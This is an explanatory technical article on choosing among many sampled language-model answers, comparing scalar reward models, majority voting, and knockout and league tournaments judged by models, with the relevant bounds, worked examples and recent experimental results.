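# Pairwise tournaments and model confidence as ways to choose among sampled answers

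## Choosing one answer from many samples, and how reward models get exploited

A language model writes text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question. In best-of-n sampling, developers have the model answer a question N times, then apply a rule that picks one answer to return. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, and its N answers to a question form the candidate pool. Best-of-n takes more computation than generating a single answer, but it needs no further training of the generator.

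Sampling many answers to a question raises the chance that at least one is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p_gen, a pool of N samples contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 - (1 - p_gen)^N. When p_gen = 0.2, this probability is 83% for 8 samples and 99.9% for 32. When p_gen = 0.01, it is only 28% for 32 samples, and reaching 95% takes about 300.

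p_gen applies to a single question, so a generator's average score can be misleading. A generator that scores 20% on a test may have a 20% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case sampling helps a lot. But if it always answers the same fifth of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, sampling adds nothing.

A correct answer in the pool helps only if the rule picks it. A rule that picks at random returns a correct answer with probability p_gen, the same as a single sample. Best-of-n can fail in two ways. The pool may contain no correct answer, which only more samples or a better generator can fix, or the rule may pick a wrong answer when the pool contains a correct one, which is a selection failure. Accuracy equals coverage minus the rate of selection failures. In the example with p_gen = 0.2 and N = 32, if a system returns the right answer 60% of the time, almost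 all of its errors are selection failures.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) formalize the same split in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. For each possible number k of correct candidates, they multiply the chance of drawing k by the chance that the rule succeeds given k, then sum the products. As N grows, k settles close to N times p_gen, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the rule chooses from a pool with about that many correct candidates.

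### Selection by a scalar reward model

One widely used rule scores each answer separately with a scalar reward model, a trained model that gives an answer one number for quality, and returns the answer with the highest score. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each candidate a strength and predicts its chance of beating another from the difference between their strengths. The fitted strength is the score. Where answers are simply right or wrong, developers can instead train the model to predict correctness, and it is then usually called a verifier.

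The weakness of this rule showed up early. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school arithmetic problems, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a verifier on the labels. They then generated 100 new solutions per problem and picked the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator answering once. Accuracy kept improving up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to the growing risk of "finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These solutions were ordinary random samples, and a larger pool was more likely to contain one.

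A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score and tracked the gold score. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is called overoptimization, where selecting harder on an imperfect score lowers true quality past some point.

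Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows d(α - βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the returned answers from what the generator would normally write, and α and β depend on the size and training data of the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n - (n - 1)/n. Because this grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline may not appear until n is very large: 1,000 samples give a divergence of about 6 and 60,000 give about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it held up when they tested it at 60,000. One reservation is that the gold score, which they treated as the truth, itself came from a model.

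#### Why the highest score misleads

An error in the score is harmless if it is the same for every answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that adds a constant to the true quality, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct. When errors differ from answer to answer, choosing the highest score favours answers whose error happens to be large and positive. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

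That alone does not explain a decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an answer's expected true quality then rises with its score, but more slowly. If quality and noise have equal variance, we should expect half of an answer's lead over the average to be real and half to be luck. Selecting harder therefore keeps raising the expected gold score, though the score used for selection overstates quality by a growing amount. The gold score did fall in their experiments, so there must have been another cause.

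Yano and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They treat the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions and ask which one produces the highest score in the pool. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the standard deviation matters more as n grows. Suppose correct answers score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A randomly drawn correct answer then outscores a randomly drawn wrong one 91% of the time. With 8 draws of each, the best correct answer scores about 5.0 and the best wrong one about 4.1. With 90 draws of each, both score about 6.0, and with 1,000, the best wrong answer scores about 7.4 and the best correct one about 6.7. The two top scores are equal at about n = exp((μ_c - μ_w)² / 2(σ_w - σ_c)²) draws of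 each, where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the pool, the best wrong answer overtakes the best correct one sooner.

Their measurements suggest that the condition is common. Across six reward models and three combinations of test set and generator, correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers' scores had the larger variance in 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the wide spread. It argues that a reward model is reliable on answers that resemble its training data and erratic on unusual ones, where formatting or other surface features can raise the score. Drawing more samples produces more of these unusual answers.

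In best-of-n, however, true quality does not always decline as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, it has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, depending on the scorer and the question.

#### Where the matter stands in 2026

Reward models have improved a lot since 2022, and the newest results are more mixed than the early ones. Yano and colleagues took a public collection of mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, and scored them all with reward models from the top of a current ranking. With one of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at 32 samples to 39% at 8,192, a small gain for 256 times as many samples. On the problems where reward hacking (their name for the rise-and-fall pattern) occurred,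 accuracy stayed at about 16% up to a few hundred samples, then fell to 5% at 8,192. Some of that fall is expected because they grouped the problems by whether hacking occurred, but it is still large, and the overall average hides it. Accuracy also often fell further behind coverage as the pools grew.

Weaker scorers do worse. Yu and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected answers with a reward model trained on the OASST dataset. On GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Both studies used generators much weaker than today's best, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems. But the mechanism requires only that the scores of wrong answers vary widely, so it does not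 depend on a weak generator.

Selection improves only slowly as the reward model gets more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain from selection when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. The gain grows roughly as the square root of log M, or of the KL divergence if that is smaller. Doubling a gain limited by data would mean going from a thousand comparisons to something like a trillion. The paper's experiments, which use up to 300,000 comparisons and again use a large model in place of human raters, fit the law closely.

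Several methods keep the scalar score but try to limit how much it can be exploited. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual to the reward model, which raised GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the same method reached only 11.0%, while selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so the reward score was evidently lowering accuracy there. Yano and colleagues instead stop sampling once the spread of scores suggests that wrong answers are about to score highest. On problems prone to reward hacking, this raised accuracy at the largest sampling budget from 5% to 9%, still well below the accuracy at 32 samples.

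### Majority voting

Majority voting, or self-consistency, is an older and simpler rule that uses no scorer. It returns the most common final answer in the pool, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total. If a generator has p_gen = 0.2 and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, majority voting will almost always be right once the pool is large enough.

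Voting has two limits. The first is that it requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. But two essays or proofs almost never match exactly, and two programs can do the same job with different code, so counting votes for these answers requires a separate test of equivalence.

The second limit of voting is that it converges on the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is right 45% of the time on some question and gives one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the success rate of voting on that question goes to zero, but slowly, because a gap of one percentage point is hard to detect in a small sample. With 100 samples the vote is close to a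 coin toss. With 10,000 the correct answer still wins about 15% of the time, and only at around 100,000 does it practically never win. A wider gap causes frequent failures with far fewer samples. If the model is right 30% of the time and gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, voting over 100 samples succeeds about one time in nine. In both examples nearly every pool of samples contains a correct answer, so when voting fails, it has almost always passed over a correct answer.

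Voting and scoring can be combined. Cobbe and colleagues let only the solutions that the verifier ranked highest vote on the answer. They found that the best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. A solution with an inflated score then has only one vote among several. This method still requires answers that can be matched.

### Two alternatives without a reward model

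The first alternative replaces separate scores with comparisons between answers. A judge is a language model asked which of two answers is better, or how good one answer is. It can be the same model that generated the answers. In a knockout tournament, the judge compares answers in pairs and eliminates the loser of each pair until one answer remains. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the tournament grows, provided that the judge is more likely than not to pick the correct answer from every pair of a correct and an incorrect one. A round-robin tournament compares every answer with every other, which takes more comparisons.

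The second alternative uses the generator's confidence. As the generator writes an answer, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a selection rule can choose the answer for which those probabilities were most concentrated. This method needs neither a judge nor matching answers.

Both proposals remove the scalar reward model, but it is disputed whether they remove the exploitation. A judge's verdict and a confidence score are also imperfect signals, and both rules search a pool for the answer that does best on the signal. Wahi points out that such a search can find a flaw without intent or training. The harm depends on which answers the errors favour. A tournament is vulnerable to wrong answers that the judge prefers to correct ones more often than not, and confidence-based selection is vulnerable to wrong answers to which the generator assigns high confidence. If such answers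 are rare but do occur, a larger pool will contain them more often, as it did for the verifier in 2021.

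## The case for knockout tournaments

The case for knockout tournaments starts from the fact that choosing the best answer from a pool does not require knowing how good any answer is. A judge that grades answers unreliably one at a time may still be able to tell which of two is better. Chen and colleagues give the common explanation that a mistake in a wrong solution is easier to notice next to a correct one.

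Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much can be lost when a judge scores each answer separately. The test used four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. Over the whole set, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but picking the highest-scoring answer gained only 21.0% of what a perfect selector would have gained over random choice. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. In a second test, with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. That test had only one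 comparison per prompt, whereas a tournament also matches winners against each other, and those later matches may be harder to judge.

### The algorithm and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues first posted their algorithm in November 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has four steps:

1. The generator writes N candidate answers, each with its reasoning, so that the judge has more to compare than a final number or letter.
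2. The algorithm pairs the candidates at random.
3. The judge compares each pair K times. The candidate that wins more than half of the comparisons advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. The winners form new pairs, and this continues until one candidate remains.

A tournament with 32 candidates has five rounds and 31 matches, so it takes 32 + 31K model calls. Matches in the same round can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows with the number of rounds, log2 N. The size of the pool need not be fixed in advance. If more computing time becomes available, a new group of candidates can go through its own tournament, and its winner then plays the earlier winner.

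The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the question at hand. The first is that p_gen is above zero. The second is that p_comp is above 0.5. This means that whenever the judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it is more likely than not to choose the correct one, whichever two answers they are. The second assumption is much the harder to meet. A judge that is right 90% of the time on most pairs but 45% of the time on one possible pair does not satisfy it, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the requirement somewhat restrictive. (They also prove a result for a league, in which each candidate meets many opponents, under a condition that tolerates some bad pairs.)

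Under these assumptions, the probability that the tournament returns a wrong answer satisfies

P(failure) ≤ (1 - p_gen)^N + ⌈log2 N⌉ · exp(-2K(p_comp - 0.5)²),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer. The second limits the chance of a selection failure.

### Why the bound holds

The proof follows one correct candidate through the tournament.

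Suppose the pool contains at least one correct candidate. Its route through the final is at most ⌈log2 N⌉ matches long. If it meets another correct candidate along the way, a correct candidate advances either way, and the proof continues with the winner. So the final answer is correct as long as no correct candidate on the route loses to a wrong one.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a loss in a single match. The judge makes K independent comparisons, and each one favours the correct candidate with probability at least p_comp. The correct candidate can lose only if it gets half the votes or less, which is at least p_comp - 0.5 below its expected share. By this inequality, the average of K independent results, each between 0 and 1, falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(-2Kt²). Setting t = p_comp - 0.5 gives an upper bound of exp(-2K(p_comp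 - 0.5)²) on the chance of losing one match.

The last step is a union bound. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Adding the chance of a wrong result in each match on the route to the chance that no candidate was correct gives the formula.

Suppose p_gen = 0.2, p_comp = 0.7, N = 32 and K = 67. The chance that none of the 32 sampled answers is correct is 0.08%. The chance that a correct answer loses a given match to a wrong one is at most 0.47%, or 2.35% over five rounds. The overall failure rate is therefore at most about 2.4%, and the tournament takes about 2,100 model calls. Chen and colleagues' simple rule for choosing K requires K = 67 for a failure rate of 5%.

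K must grow with the inverse square of the margin by which p_comp exceeds one half. At p_comp = 0.55 the margin is a quarter as large, so the same rule requires about 1,060 comparisons per match. This is somewhat more than necessary, since the bound already falls below 5% at about K = 925, but even that means nearly 29,000 calls for one question.

Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the risk. By the exact binomial formula, a judge that is right 70% of the time picks the wrong answer in a majority vote of 67 comparisons about 0.03% of the time. With exact probabilities in the same proof, 31 comparisons per match, or about 1,000 calls in total, are enough to meet the 5% target at p_comp = 0.7. At p_comp = 0.55, roughly 540 comparisons per match are enough.

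The required N and K grow only with the logarithm of the desired reliability, which matters most for tasks with many steps. A generator that gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time completes the whole task about once in ten million attempts. With a tournament at every step, each step's failure rate need only be a tenth of the target for the whole task, which raises N and K modestly.

### Adding candidates while K stays fixed

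In practice nobody knows p_comp for a new question, so K is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which K stays fixed, possibly at 1, and only the number of candidates grows.

Let p be the probability that a candidate entering a given round is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates were correct, or if exactly one was and the judge chose it. For a judge that is right with probability p_comp in every such match, the probability for the next round is

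p' = p² + 2p(1 - p) · p_comp = p + (2p_comp - 1)(p - p²).

The added term is positive whenever p_comp is above 0.5 and p lies between 0 and 1, so every round raises the share of correct candidates. Starting from p = 0.2 with p_comp = 0.7 and K = 1, the share after each round is 26%, 34%, 43%, 53%, 63% and 72%. A tournament with 64 candidates therefore has a 72% success rate and takes only 127 calls.

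For larger K, the formula uses the probability that a majority of the K comparisons are right, which is 0.84 for K = 5. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| Candidates (N) | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 34% | 45% |
| 16 | 53% | 78% |
| 64 | 72% | 96% |
| 256 | 87% | 99.5% |

With 64 candidates and K = 5, the tournament takes 379 calls and is right 96% of the time. This is far fewer calls than the earlier bound suggests, because the earlier proof follows a single correct candidate and ignores the others. A pool of 64 with p_gen = 0.2 holds about 13 correct candidates on average, and if the judge wrongly eliminates one, another can still win.

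With K fixed, however, the failure rate falls slowly as N grows. Once most surviving candidates are correct, each doubling of N multiplies the failure rate by about 2(1 - p_comp), which is 0.6 in the example with K = 1. The failure rate then falls roughly as N^-0.74, so cutting it tenfold takes about 23 times as many candidates. Raising N and K together makes it fall exponentially. The theorem's general formula also overestimates how many candidates are needed. In this example, it gives 65,536 candidates to guarantee a 5% failure rate, but repeating the calculation round by round shows that 2,048 are enough.

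### Older results on noisy comparisons

The question of how many comparisons to make in each round predates language models. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how to find the largest of N numbers when each comparison is independently correct with probability p above one half. If comparisons were always correct, N - 1 would be enough. The obvious remedy for errors is to repeat every comparison until a mistake in any of them is unlikely, which takes on the order of N log(N/Q) comparisons to keep the total failure rate below Q.

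Feige and colleagues showed that finding the maximum of N numbers with noisy comparisons takes on the order of N log(1/Q) comparisons, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a fixed Q, the average number of comparisons per item therefore does not rise with N. Producing a full ranking takes more comparisons than picking a winner because the average per item does rise with N.

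One of their methods is a knockout, which they compare to the NBA basketball championship. Each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Half of all the matches take place in the first round, so extra games add most to the total there and almost nothing in the final, which is a single match. The total stays below 3N games however many teams take part. The chance that the best team is eliminated shrinks quickly from one round to the next, so the sum of these chances stays bounded. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a constant times log(1/Q) brings the failure rate down to Q.

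Using more comparisons in later rounds helps even in a small tournament. Suppose a pool of 32 contains one correct answer, and the judge is right 70% of the time. If every match uses 13 comparisons, 403 in total, the correct answer wins the tournament 72% of the time. If the five rounds instead use 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 comparisons per match, the total is 415 and the correct answer wins 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues use the same K in every round, so their algorithm doesn't get this gain.

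*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) returns to the problem and treats procedures that choose each comparison based on earlier results separately from those that fix all comparisons beforehand. A knockout is the first kind, since later pairings depend on which answers won. The first theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes independent errors, as Feige and colleagues did. Repeating a comparison would not correct a persistent error, one that the judge makes every time it sees the same pair.

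### Experiments with the algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested the knockout mainly on GPQA, a set of more than a thousand graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They used two open models, Llama3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, first separately and then together, with each model writing half of the candidates and making half of the comparisons in every match. K was 4. The models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and half of the comparisons showed the two answers in reverse order because judges tend to favour one position.

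The mixed pair was meant to satisfy the theorem's assumptions on more questions. Suppose one model has p_gen = 0.2 and p_comp = 0.7 on a question where the other cannot produce a correct answer and judges at random. An equal mixture of the two has p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.6 on that question, which satisfies the assumptions. If the models' strengths are reversed on a second question, the mixture satisfies the assumptions on both questions, while each model alone satisfies them on only one.

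On GPQA, the mixed pair's accuracy rose from 45% with one sample to 55% with 64 candidates. QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, improved from 60% to 72% on the GPQA-diamond subset with 16 candidates and K = 2. At the same N, the knockout beat majority voting for every model except Llama3.1.

A knockout makes more calls than a vote on the same pool, so comparing them at equal N favours the knockout. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared them at a similar number of calls. For the mixed pair, the knockout with 8 candidates and at most 40 calls was more accurate than majority voting with 64. For QwQ-32B, the knockout with 4 candidates and at most 12 calls was more accurate than voting with 16. These comparisons count only calls, but a call that reads two full solutions can use more compute than one that writes a short answer.

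The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once and reported no error bars. The tree structure makes up for this a little at small N, since one tournament with 64 candidates contains 32 independent tournaments with 2 candidates and 16 with 4, but the result at the largest N still comes from a single run. A gain of ten points over more than a thousand questions is too large to be chance, though small differences between methods could be.

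The effect also varied by subject on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. In engineering, accuracy improved with N for both models and for the mixture. In philosophy, Llama3.1 improved more than the other two. Chen and colleagues' intuition is that a judge can check reasoning by comparing two solutions, but comparing answers won't supply a fact the judge lacks. When the judge lacks the fact, p_comp may be close to or below one half.

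Their experiments did not really test the benefit of a large K. Accuracy hardly changed once K reached 2 for a single model or 4 for the mixed pair. The researchers attribute this mainly to the low temperature of 0.1 that they used for comparisons, which makes repeated calls give nearly the same output. Two comparisons were enough to cover both orders of the pair, and four covered both orders with both models. Under the formulas, a majority of two independent comparisons, with ties settled by a coin flip, would be right exactly as often as a single comparison, so any benefit of the second must have come from reversing the order. The gains in these experiments came from more candidates, and the experiments did not show the exponential gain from larger K that the theory predicts.

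### Why the guarantee applies to each question separately

The theorems are consistent with the best result on GPQA-diamond, which was 72%. They do not imply accuracy close to 100% on a whole test, because p_gen and p_comp each describe a single question. As the computation grows, the theorem guarantees success on each question that meets both conditions, but it guarantees nothing about the others. Accuracy on a whole test can then be expected to reach at least the share of questions that meet both conditions.

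A judge's average accuracy is therefore as poor a guide to a tournament's results as a generator's average score. A judge with 80% average accuracy may be right 80% of the time on every pair, in which case a large enough tournament will solve every question the generator can solve at all. But if it is always right on eight questions out of ten and always wrong on the other two, no tournament will solve those two unless the pool contains only correct answers.

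Chen and colleagues checked this by estimating p_comp for each question from the matches in their earlier tournaments, giving more weight to later rounds. They then ran new tournaments on the questions where the estimate was above 0.5 and the pool contained both correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80% as N grew, more than double the gain on the full set, but then levelled off. With a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7, accuracy came closer to 100%.

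The plateau is to be expected given the assumption. The theorem requires the judge to beat chance on every possible pair, but the estimate is an average over the pairs that happened to meet, so a question can pass the filter even if a particular wrong answer usually beats the correct ones. The filter also cannot be used in practice to decide when to run a tournament, because it requires the answer key.

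### Knockouts with newer models

In a more recent test, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) sampled 8 candidates per question from Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2 and ran two kinds of knockout, with smaller models of the same families as judges. In the first, which is close to the design of Chen and colleagues, the judge chose the better solution overall five times per match. In the second, five judges each compared the solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the candidate with more votes advanced. The tests were AIME and HMMT (mathematics competitions), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and a task of naming a legal square for the last move in a chess game.

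| Test | Generator | Majority voting | Knockout, same question five times | Knockout, five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| HLE | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 48.0% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| HLE | GPT-5.2 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
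| Chess moves | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Chess moves | GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

The general question did worse than majority voting in five of the eight cases. Some of the differences are tiny (one problem out of 93 for Gemini on HMMT), but on HLE Gemini got 14 fewer questions right out of 300 with the general question than with voting. The version with aspects beat voting in seven of the eight cases. Both versions use five votes per match, so the number of votes cannot explain the difference between them. Guan and Du attribute it to the variety of the criteria, because five calls with the same prompt tend to make the same mistakes. For the theory, this means that five votes from one judge may be far less informative than five independent votes.

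The judges with aspects were also fairly accurate in individual matches. Across these four tests, their combined vote favored the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. These figures are averages, so p_comp could still be 0.5 or lower for a particular question.

Guan and Du then separated the failures by cause, using 16 candidates per question. For GPT-5.2 on HMMT, 57% of the problems had no correct candidate, and the judge passed over an available correct one in only 1.1%. On HLE, those figures were 72% and 12.7%. Most errors on both benchmarks therefore came from the generator. When a correct candidate was available, the tournament chose one on about 97% of HMMT problems but only about 55% of HLE questions.

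A knockout also depends on luck in the draw, because two strong candidates can meet early. Guan and Du repeated each tournament with five random draws. For both generators, accuracy on HMMT varied by 4.3 points between the best and worst draws. They regard this range as small, and it was mostly narrower on the other tests. But on HMMT the range is as large as the tournament's lead over majority voting for Gemini-3.1-Pro, so that lead is less secure than it appears in the table.

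### Judges trained for knockouts

The judges so far were general-purpose models following a prompt, but researchers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a mathematics problem and two solutions together, reason about both, and label each as correct or incorrect.

To make training data, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write 24 solutions to each of about 426,000 problems. When a problem had both right and wrong solutions, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged a knockout tournament between them. The 343,000 tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons, but Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in only 1.3 million of them, or 59%. The researchers discarded the rest, then removed outputs that did not follow the required format, which left 432,000 examples. Because the examples came from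 tournaments, the judge trained on the kind of pairs it would later face.

Their tournament differs from Chen and colleagues' in several ways. Candidates with the same final answer form a team, and matches take place only between teams, so the judge never compares two solutions that agree. If the judge labels one solution correct and the other incorrect, the correct one advances. If it labels both correct, a random one advances, and if it labels both incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament ends when all remaining candidates have the same answer. This saves comparisons, but it requires final answers that a program can match, as majority voting does.

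Liu and colleagues tested the judge with three generators and pools of 16, 32 and 64 solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, its average accuracy was 73.0%, against 69.4% for majority voting and 66.3% for the best of eight reward models. On the harder Olympiad Bench, the averages were 33.9%, 32.8% and 30.0%. Majority voting was ahead in two of the nine Olympiad Bench settings, although the paper says that its method consistently outperforms the others. The method has a clear advantage over reward models, but its lead over voting on Olympiad Bench is about one point.

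On MATH-500, the gains came mostly from problems that the generator often got wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, the trained judge picked a correct answer for 62% of the problems in the second-hardest quarter, while the two reward models used for comparison did so for 43% and 30%. In the hardest quarter, the judge did so for 10%, against 3% and 6% for the reward models. All three methods picked correct answers for nearly every problem in the easiest quarter.

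Liu and colleagues also trained a judge that reads one solution at a time, and compared it with a second version of the pairwise judge trained with the same computing budget, problems and generator. When both labelled solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, the pairwise judge was right more often, with 70.4% against 67.7% on MATH-500 and 64.2% against 56.9% on Olympiad Bench. They then used the two judges to select answers on MATH-500. Choosing the solution that the single-solution judge rated most likely to be correct was 78.6% accurate with 16 solutions but 76.4% with 64, while the knockout rose from 78.3% to 79.2%. The difference at 64 solutions is 14 problems out of 500, and the test covers one generator, but the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues tested in 2021 also lost accuracy when it had more solutions to choose from.

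## The case for comparing each candidate with many opponents

A knockout tournament drops a candidate after one lost match. The earlier example had a pool of 32 with one correct answer and a judge that is right 70% of the time. If the judge compares each pair once, the correct answer wins all five of its matches only 17% of the time. If it meets a wrong answer that the judge usually prefers, repeating the comparison makes its loss more likely.

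A league drops nobody. Every candidate meets several opponents, and the rule returns the candidate with the best overall record.

### The league algorithm

Chen and colleagues analysed a league alongside their knockout. The generator writes N candidates as before. For each one, the algorithm draws K opponents at random from the rest of the pool, possibly drawing the same opponent more than once, and asks the judge for one comparison with each. A win counts 1, a loss 0 and a tie 0.5. The average of these results is the candidate's estimated win rate, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the highest one. (In the knockout, K was the number of times the judge compared the same pair.)

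The league takes N calls to write the answers and N × K calls to judge them. No comparison depends on the result of another, so they can all run at once. The league therefore finishes in two sequential steps, while a knockout with 32 candidates takes six.

The guarantee uses an answer's true win rate, which is its average result against fresh answers from the same generator. Chen and colleagues divide the possible answers to a question into wrong answers, strong correct answers and weak correct answers. They assume that the generator writes a strong correct answer with some probability p_cs above zero, and that the true win rate of every strong correct answer is at least Δ higher than that of any wrong answer. Weak correct answers can have any win rate. Under this assumption,

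P(failure) ≤ (1 - p_cs)^N + 2N · exp(-KΔ²/8) + 2N · exp(-(N - 1)Δ²/8).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no strong correct answer. The other two use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that either of two errors in the estimated win rates reaches Δ/4. One error arises because the K comparisons are only a sample of the matches a candidate could play within the pool, and the other because the pool is only a sample of what the generator could write. If both errors stay below Δ/4 for every candidate, every estimate is within Δ/2 of the true win rate, so a strong correct answer must rank above every wrong one. The factor N comes from a union bound over the candidates.

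### Why some misjudged pairs do no harm

Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The generator writes the correct answer A 20% of the time, the wrong answer B 20% of the time and the wrong answer C 60% of the time. The judge prefers A to C 90% of the time, but it prefers B to A 60% of the time and B to C 50% of the time. The knockout's guarantee doesn't apply here because the judge is usually wrong when it compares A and B.

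In a league, A's true win rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72, counting a match between two identical answers as even. B's is 0.52 and C's is 0.42. The margin Δ is therefore 0.2, and a large enough league almost always returns A. A loses to B more often than it wins, but the generator writes B only 20% of the time, so these matches have a limited effect on A's win rate.

We can calculate round by round how often a knockout with one comparison per match would return A on the same question. The chance rises from 20% with one candidate to 63% with 64, then falls to 49% with 1,024 and eventually to zero. After the early rounds remove most copies of C, A mostly meets B and usually loses to it.

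The league can also fail. In a second example, the frequencies are the same, but the judge prefers A to each wrong answer 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The knockout's assumption holds, but A's win rate is only 0.58, while B's is 0.72 because B does so well against C, the most common answer. As the league grows, it becomes more likely to return the wrong answer B. So neither method's assumption implies the other's.

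Chen and colleagues also note that one wrong answer with an unusually high win rate can break the league's assumption, much as adversarial solutions fooled the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. They expect this to be less of a problem than when answers are scored separately, because comparison is generally more reliable. That expectation depends on how judges behave, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

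### How many opponents are enough

Taken literally, the theorem requires an impractical number of comparisons for a league. With Δ = 0.2 and a target failure rate of 5%, it requires about 2,500 candidates with about 2,500 comparisons each, or more than six million calls for one question. For 16 candidates and the same Δ, the formula gives an upper bound of about 60, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof requires an accurate record for every candidate, including the weak ones, and has to allow for the worst-case distribution of results.

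Much smaller leagues work in simple cases. In the earlier example, p_gen is 0.2 and the judge prefers any correct answer to any wrong one 70% of the time. If the judge picks each answer half the time when both are correct or both are wrong, Δ is again 0.2. In a full round-robin of 64 candidates, which takes 2,016 comparisons, correct answers win about 66% of their matches and wrong ones about 46%. Chance typically shifts a candidate's win rate by about 6 percentage points, so a correct answer almost always finishes first.

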